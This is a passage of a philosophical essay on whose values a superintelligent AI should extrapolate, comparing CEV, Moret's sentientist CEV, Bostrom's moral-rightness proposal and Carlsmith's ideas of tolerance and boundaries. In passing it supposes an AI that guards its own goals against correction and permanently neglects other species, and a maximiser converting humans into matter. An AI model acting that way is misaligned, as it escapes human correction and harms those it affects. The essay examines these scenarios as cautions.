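Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that CEV leaves animals and future digital minds to rely on the goodwill of the people it consults, since it consults only human beings who are alive now. If the company that builds the first superintelligence had it extrapolate only the chief executive's volition, or only the volitions of men, everyone else would be in the same position. After enough reflection, the chief executive or the men might care about everybody equally, but most people would still refuse to rely on that.

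This kind of mistake could be permanent. A government that neglects part of its population may fall or change its laws, but an AI that controls a galaxy and protects its own goals might neglect Muehlhauser's five alien species forever.

People also have a poor record of judging who matters. Yudkowsky imagined showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000, and thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, says one advantage of CEV is that it leaves room for moral growth. But any prediction of that growth has to start from people as they are, and Moret thinks their treatment of animals is evidence about where it would end. He asks readers to imagine that men had treated all other people as humans treat farm animals, making them suffer throughout their lives and killing nearly all of them before adulthood. We would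 then have more reason to fear an AI that consulted only men. Factory farming should likewise make us more worried about an AI that consults only humans, though we can't infer from it how worried to be.

Leaving animals out isn't a neutral default. Animal Ethics, an advocacy group, argues in *Why current language models should align* that developers who train today's language models to avoid racism and sexism, but not to consider animal suffering, have assumed that animals' interests can be ignored. Moret similarly argues that the designers of a superintelligence can't leave it to decide whose interests count, because they have to settle that before it has anyone to consult.

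### Concern for other minds as a human value

The commenter who raised the problems of computability and cancellation in 2011 also replied to this charge. The commenter pointed out that Muehlhauser, himself human, cared about the five species, and argued that the example would never have occurred to him if nothing in human values could lead thoughtful people to care about aliens. The commenter also thought that smarter and better-informed people tend to have less parochial moral views, and expected strong support for other intelligent life once everybody had heard all the arguments. If humanity still didn't care after that reflection, the commenter was willing to defer to its judgement.

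The first part of this reply is convincing. Anyone who calls CEV arbitrary is relying on a human sense of fairness. Yudkowsky made a similar point to people who feared that the rest of humanity was too nasty to consult. He argued that they must be comparing humanity with something nicer, and since they can imagine it, their own minds contain the standard that the AI needs to find.

But a standard that comes from human minds can still require people to consult other minds. Moret is human, and he judges that the AI should extrapolate the volition of animals as well. The reply therefore supports using human judgement to design the AI, which nearly everyone has to do, but it doesn't show that the AI should consult only humans.

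The prediction that reflection will make people less parochial is also much less certain. Another participant in the thread, a vegetarian, often heard people say that they understood what eating meat involved and didn't care. More information won't change their minds. The participant warned against generalising from the intelligent and reasonable people one knows, who may be outliers.

However, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a reference site, argues that vegans needn't seize control of CEV to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, which could presumably supply meat without using animals, so a small group with strong objections could prevail.

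Suppose a practice that harms animals is worth 1 to each of ninety people, and ten others each object to it with a strength of 10. If we treat CEV as a simple sum, the total is 90 − 100 = −10, and the AI forbids the practice. If the ten object with a strength of 5, the total is 90 − 50 = 40, and the AI allows it. The AI also allows it if the objections stay at 10 but the practice is worth 2 to each of the ninety, because the total is then 180 − 100 = 80. These sums don't count the animals' own suffering, so the animals' protection depends on how many people object, how strongly they object, and how much everyone else gains from the practice.

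Yudkowsky had another reason to expect a kind result. When the AI combines people's wishes, two groups' hatred for each other cancels out, but the wishes of people who care about everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This is plausible for conflicts between groups of humans. It is less reassuring for animals, because most humans favour their own species, and in a group of only humans, nobody favours other species over humans strongly enough to cancel that out.

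### Why not start from one person?

A second commenter in 2011 pointed out that the reply would also justify extrapolating from just one person's values. If the AI can find concern for aliens by studying humans, it can find concern for humans by studying a single person, such as the chief executive, who presumably cares about other people.

The same commenter suggested resolving this by treating the choice between favouring oneself and giving others a fair influence as itself a moral question. Someone who is confident that sharing influence is right should then build an AI that consults everyone. The commenter added that fairness is only a rule of thumb, which reflection might improve, perhaps by including aliens from the start. On this view, designers who include only humans are acting on their present moral judgement, and they should change whom they include if they find a good reason.

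Yudkowsky offered a test for such judgements. In his example, a man called Dennis thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky proposed inviting advice on building the AI and deleting each adviser's name before reading the advice. Dennis then can't recommend himself, and he wouldn't want anyone else to own the world, so the best general advice he can give is to ignore claims like his own. Yudkowsky also asked what he would want terrorists to do if they were writing a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. He concluded that he shouldn't program in his own creed, since he wouldn't want them to program in theirs.

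The test works against Dennis, but it also raises a problem for CEV. If advisers must also leave out the name of their species, "consult only humans" becomes "consult only your own species". Few people would want the Babyeaters, or any other aliens who might reach Earth with their own AI, to follow that advice.

There is also a practical reason to consult everyone. In Arbital's example, Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's, but she can't expect Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to agree unless they think her volition is closer to theirs than Bob's is. Consulting everybody is the obvious compromise, and it is easiest to accept before anyone knows what the AI will conclude. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program in a figure, but they could agree to have an AI work it out from the evidence.

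This explains why people who might otherwise fight over an AI would agree to share it. Some critics of Moret think it also explains why CEV stops at humans. Humans will decide what AI systems care about, and they need one another's cooperation, whereas squirrels and undiscovered aliens can neither help nor interfere. But CEV also consults infants and people who have never heard of AI, who can't interfere either. According to Moret, Yudkowsky thinks a programmer would be a "jerk" to leave such people out. If the programmers include people with no power because excluding them would be wrong, they need a further argument for excluding nonhumans.

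One participant in the 2011 thread asked who should take part in deciding what fairness is, and recalled a story in which several people find a cake and one of them says the fair division is for him to have all of it. The others would be making a mistake if they compromised with him about the meaning of "fair". But if they settle the question without him, they have decided whose opinion counts before agreeing on a fair way to decide. Consulting all possible minds doesn't avoid this problem, since those minds include every mind that would claim the whole cake, and the designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

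Somebody therefore has to choose a starting group without the authority of a larger group. How much the choice matters depends on whether different groups would reach the same conclusions. Michael Smith argued that all rational agents would, but Moret points out that Yudkowsky can't assume this. If keeping animals out of the starting group is important, including them must change what the AI does, so human concern for animals can't perfectly substitute for consulting them. This argument is good but not decisive, because an extrapolated squirrel might change the AI's behaviour in ways that don't help squirrels.

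### If people remain indifferent

Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that people would remain selfish however long they reflected. He imagined that only 20% of humanity would turn out to care about being nice. The other 80% might vote for a rule that lets anyone do what they like with their own computers, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would offend the 20% but otherwise harm none of the voters. The majority might even rewrite the procedure so that it consulted only themselves.

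He regarded this as a real possibility but still opposed ruling it out in advance, because a programmer who adjusts CEV until it gives the answer they want has taken the decision away from humanity. He would let the programmers abandon the project, or appoint a "Last Judge" who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. If the judge rejected it, they could try another procedure, such as extrapolating an idealised person with an initial push towards altruism, but he thought they should allow themselves only about three attempts. The digital minds in his example would then depend on one judge's conscience, although CEV was meant to give nobody a special vote.

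He treated chimpanzees similarly. The programmers would start with the people alive today, and the majority's extrapolated volition could decide whether to give chimpanzees citizenship in the next version of the procedure.

Starting with a small group seems to have an advantage, because the group can add members later, while a mind that already has a vote may be hard to remove. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning to prefer a collective procedure to one that gave each person control over their own affairs, because a collective could choose individual control later, but individuals with separate powers could not easily go back. But the fact that a group can add members isn't a good reason to expect that it will. If it leaves out chimpanzees by mistake, only its members' goodwill can correct the mistake, and in the 80% example the members use their power to make the group smaller.

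Moret thinks non-humans have much more at stake than the people a chief executive's AI would ignore. He worries about suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering that has occurred on Earth. People who love nature might have the AI spread wild animals to other planets, where many would starve or be eaten alive. The AI might also run detailed simulations of history or evolution, or build programs to help with its work, without noticing or caring that some of the simulated beings or programs could suffer.

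Moret argues that the victims of such a disaster are more likely to be animals or digital minds than biological humans. Copying a digital mind takes few resources compared with raising a child. Wild animals go on breeding without supervision, whereas humans in agony would try to escape, resist or stop having children. It is also harder to tell whether an unfamiliar mind is suffering, so someone could cause the suffering without meaning to. These reasons don't show that a disaster is likely under CEV. Moret claims only that the probability isn't negligible, and his argument depends on how bad the disaster would be.

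### Extrapolating animals and digital minds

Moret proposes sentientist CEV, in which the AI would act on what all sentient beings would agree they wanted after long reflection under better conditions. The AI would consult any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning that it can have good or bad experiences. This covers many invertebrates as well as vertebrates, but it is still a much smaller population than all possible minds because it includes only beings that exist.

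The AI would work from a model of each animal's mind, as it would with humans, so it wouldn't change a real squirrel. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want. But people can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and a squirrel's simpler mind might be easier to model.

That may underestimate the difficulty. Yudkowsky discussed a similar problem with human infants. A six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the goal of becoming an adult, which comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated from the infant's mind alone might turn it into something that was neither a child nor a recognisable adult, so Yudkowsky would let other people's wishes help determine how an infant should develop. A squirrel that acquired language and moral philosophy would have changed even more, and it isn't clear that its opinions would still represent the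 squirrel. The AI wouldn't need those opinions to know that a squirrel in a trap wants to get out. Societies already protect people with severe dementia without working out what they would want after long reflection.

Moret's treatment of future minds is more successful. In the earlier example, an AI could either satisfy ten minds or neglect them to make a million copies of a mind that wants only a red button pressed. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action would make the copies, so Moret rejects that rule. His AI would consider only what the beings that exist at the moment of decision would want, so it would satisfy the ten. Because this group is updated at each decision, a child born tomorrow would be included from tomorrow, whereas she would never be included if the group were fixed today.

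The rule relies on the existing beings to foresee which new minds they would be giving a say. Moret expects their extrapolated volitions to take this into account, and so not to favour creating a crowd of button-lovers. But some existing beings might want to create allies who share their goals. One critic also pointed out that the AI will have to side with a utility monster, a being that gains vastly more than anyone else from the same resources, if it ever meets one.

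It also leaves a gap in the protection against suffering. Moret thinks astronomical suffering would become almost impossible, because the victims would object as soon as they existed and the AI would act on their objections. That would stop a disaster that unfolded over many decisions, such as the slow spread of wild animals across a planet, but it would do less for a simulated mind that was created, suffered and ended during a single action, before the AI next checked what anyone wanted. Such a mind would have to rely on the concern of those who already existed, as it would under CEV.

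Moret also answers several objections that he attributes to Yudkowsky. One is that animals' volitions may differ from ours in ways we wouldn't like, since many wild animals want to hunt. Moret replies that their prey would be in the group too, and that the wish to avoid agony is probably the strongest any being can have. This makes a cruel outcome less likely if the AI gives strong wishes more weight. Another objection is that including animals takes sides with the people who care about them against those who don't. Moret answers that leaving animals out also takes a side, and that animals have a claim to representation because the AI's decisions will affect them.

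A larger group may also contain minds that want others to suffer, and the wrong rules can let them do great damage. Arbital describes a procedure in which people negotiate over the future, and if they fail to agree, a random person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of them would like to create a hell for everybody else, which each victim would value at −100, while any other dictator would create a world that each person values at 1. If the talks fail, an ordinary person's expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. The 1% can then offer to hurt nobody in exchange for all the resources. Accepting is rational for an ordinary person, who would get 0 rather than −0.01. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection, and in a note added to the page in 2023 he agreed that it is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

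The example concerns humans, so CEV also needs protection against such wishes. But designers know roughly how common these wishes are among people and know nothing about how common they are among extrapolated squirrels or aliens.

Moret's own doubts are mostly practical. An AI designed to value digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering. A sign error might make it pursue the exact opposite of what all sentient beings want. Some of these accidents would be worse the closer the design came to capturing everything of value. Pressing for the proposal could also provoke opponents and leave animals worse off. Moret concludes that there are very strong reasons for the proposal, but that it isn't clear whether anyone should try to build such an AI.

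### Asking the AI to find out what is right

CEV and Moret's version both base the AI's goal on what some group would want. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers a proposal he calls "moral rightness", which gives an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and relies on its superior intelligence to find out what that is. If there are no suitable moral truths to find, the AI would fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

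This is the closest of these proposals to Muehlhauser's original question, since the AI would look for the reasons that exist whether or not any human responds to them. It would also remove the need to choose a starting group. If hens have moral claims, the AI would discover them even if humans were indifferent to them.

It is hard to say what the AI should look for. Arbital points out that programmers have to give the machine a question it can compute, and the word "right" doesn't give it one. They need to understand the question well enough to explain why an AI that counts paperclips isn't answering it. Yudkowsky thought CEV already covered the case in which the answer is accessible to us. If some moral argument would convince every open-minded human, people's extrapolated volitions would accept it, and the AI would act on it. The two proposals therefore differ most when something is right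 but humans would reject it even after unlimited reflection, a possibility that an externalist such as Scanlon could allow.

The truth might also be unwelcome. If the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever experiences pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggests that people might prefer an AI that does what humanity's extrapolated volition favours among the morally permissible options. He notes that this AI could keep the Milky Way for humanity and still have about a hundred billion galaxies to fill with pleasure. On the pleasure theory, this is almost as good as using everything, but a strict maximiser would still convert the Milky Way too.

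The next table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Whom the AI consults | Whom it protects | What happens if humans are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's extrapolated volition | That person | Anyone the person would care about | Others are safe only if this person is an exception |
| CEV | All humans alive now | Humans, and others whom enough humans would care about | Non-humans lose their protection |
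| Sentientist CEV | All existing beings that may be sentient | The same beings, with new ones joining as they appear | Non-humans' own wishes still count |
| Moral rightness | Nobody | Whoever has moral claims | Nothing changes, unless there are no moral truths and the AI falls back on CEV |
| Moral permissibility | All humans alive now, within moral limits | Whoever the limits cover, and others whom humans would care about | The limits still apply |

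### Living alongside minds with other values

All these proposals, apart from moral rightness, require deciding whose wishes should shape the future. People who disagree about values often live alongside each other without deciding this. Neighbours of different religions can stay out of each other's houses without admiring each other's way of life or combining their beliefs into a weighted sum.

Carlsmith (2024) takes up this idea in *Being nicer than Clippy*, where Clippy is a nickname for an AI that wants only paperclips. He worries about a tendency in writing about AI risk to distrust more and more agents, including other humans, because the future might go badly by our standards if their considered values alone shaped it. Someone who reasons this way may conclude that they must take control first, which makes them look rather like Clippy to everybody else. Carlsmith wants us to be a species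 that aliens wouldn't fear as we fear paperclip maximisers. His alternatives involve niceness, liberal tolerance and respect for boundaries, and he thinks existing ethical and political traditions can teach us much about sharing power among agents with different values.

An AI that followed this advice could leave the five species in control of their own planets without knowing what each wanted or how strongly, so it would avoid most of the problems of normalisation. It would also have no reason to promote the aliens' goals on Earth, which is the part of the universal utility function that most people find hardest to accept.

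Tolerance is harder when one mind's way of life consists of harming another. If the AI draws its boundary around the whole Babyeater civilisation, it will leave the adults to eat their children. If it draws one around each individual, it will have to intervene, and the adults will see it as an invader. The Babyeaters would not agree on where the boundary belongs, so the designers would need a view about the moral claims of children to draw it. They would have the same problem with wild animals, since a boundary around a forest protects the animals from people but leaves the foxes to eat the rabbits.

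Respect for boundaries also applies only to minds that exist or will exist. A merely possible alien has no territory to invade, and an AI doesn't violate its boundaries by never creating it.

Designers could combine the approaches by consulting humans about most things while giving other sentient beings protections that no human majority could remove. Yudkowsky expected that humanity's extrapolated volition might adopt a bill of rights, but he refused to write one into the first version. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. This argument is stronger for some rights than for others. A mistaken right to property could cause serious problems forever, but it is hard to see what future generations would lose by a rule against torturing digital minds for fun.

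*Time to think about ASI constitutions* proposes that people start drafting a founding document for superintelligent AI, and raises the question of how it could avoid resting purely on human interests without claiming to speak from the point of view of the universe. A bill of rights for sentient beings would be one answer. Humans would write it based on their current beliefs about other minds, but it would give animals such as hens some protection before humanity had finished reflecting on those beliefs.
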